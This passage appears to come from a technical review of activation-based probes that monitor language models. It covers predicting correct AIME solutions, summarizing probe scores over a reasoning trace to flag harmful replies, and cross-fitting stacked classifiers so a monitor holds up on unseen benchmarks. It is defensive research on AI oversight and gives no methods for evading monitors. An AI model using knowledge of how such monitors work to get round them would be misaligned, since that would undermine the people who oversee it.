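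Liang and colleagues tested it on solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It correctly classified 80.9% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to the 2024 problems, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o, which was shown only the text after the reasoning. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 81.1% and 80.1%. Judging by the detection rates, about 78% of the larger model's solutions were correct, so calling every solution correct would have scored nearly as well.

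The distance to the success centroid can also rank several attempts at one problem. With the smaller model, a majority vote among 64 attempts solved 56.7% of the 30 problems from 2024, and a vote among the 16 best-ranked attempts solved 70.0%, a gain of only four problems.

A classifier that uses features of the text can be a tougher baseline than GPT-4o. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a solution was correct and compared it with a classifier that used eleven text features, including how often the model backtracked. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 in both of their models, and the text classifier had 0.78 and 0.77. Much of what an activation readout picks up about correctness may therefore be visible in the text.

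A trajectory over tokens can also be summarized. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) first combine the layers by stacking, which did as well as the best single layer or slightly better. They then follow the combined score as the model reasons and compute its trend, variability and peaks. These summaries raised the AUROC for predicting harmful replies or wrong answers by an average of 21.7 points where a single score for the whole text was weak. They added little or nothing where that score was already good, as on ToxicChat.

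### Keeping the second classifier honest

With both stacking and summaries, the second classifier has to learn how much to trust each margin. It will misjudge this if it is trained on margins from the same examples used to fit the readouts.

As an extreme case, suppose layer 1 has 4,096 coordinates but no information about the class, and there are 2,000 training prompts. By Cover's count, a linear readout can separate these prompts perfectly whatever their labels. Suppose layer 2 has a centroid readout that is right 80% of the time. Layer 1's readout does better on the training prompts, so the second classifier relies on it and is close to guessing on new prompts.

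Cross-fitting prevents this by making sure that the second classifier only learns from margins on examples the readouts haven't seen:

1. Divide the training examples into, say, five parts, with near-copies in the same part.
2. For each part, fit the readouts of all layers on the other four parts and use them to score it.
3. Train the second classifier on the resulting margins, which now cover every training example.
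4. Refit the readouts on all the training examples, and use these for new inputs.

In the extreme case, layer 1's margins would now be right about half the time, and the second classifier would give them almost no weight. This method requires six fits per layer instead of one, or 192 for a model with 32 layers. The final readouts also differ slightly from the five that produced the margins, so any threshold still needs to be checked on separate data.

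With plenty of data, it is simpler to set some aside for fitting the layer weights. Lee and colleagues computed their class means from the training images and fitted the weights on separate validation images.

Sim and Park describe fitting both the readouts and the final classifier on the training split, and they report no cross-fitting. This doesn't inflate their test results, because the test prompts played no part in either step. But it probably made the final classifier give too much weight to the linear and neighbour margins compared with the centroid margins, which are much less prone to overfitting. It could also hide differences between layers, since a linear readout that separates the training prompts almost perfectly at every layer gives little indication of which layers will work on new prompts.

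Ordinary cross-fitting would correct for overfitting to individual prompts but not to whole benchmarks, because every part would contain prompts from every benchmark. For a monitor that has to handle unfamiliar data, each part could instead be one complete benchmark. The second classifier would then learn which margins remain reliable on a benchmark that the readouts were not trained on.
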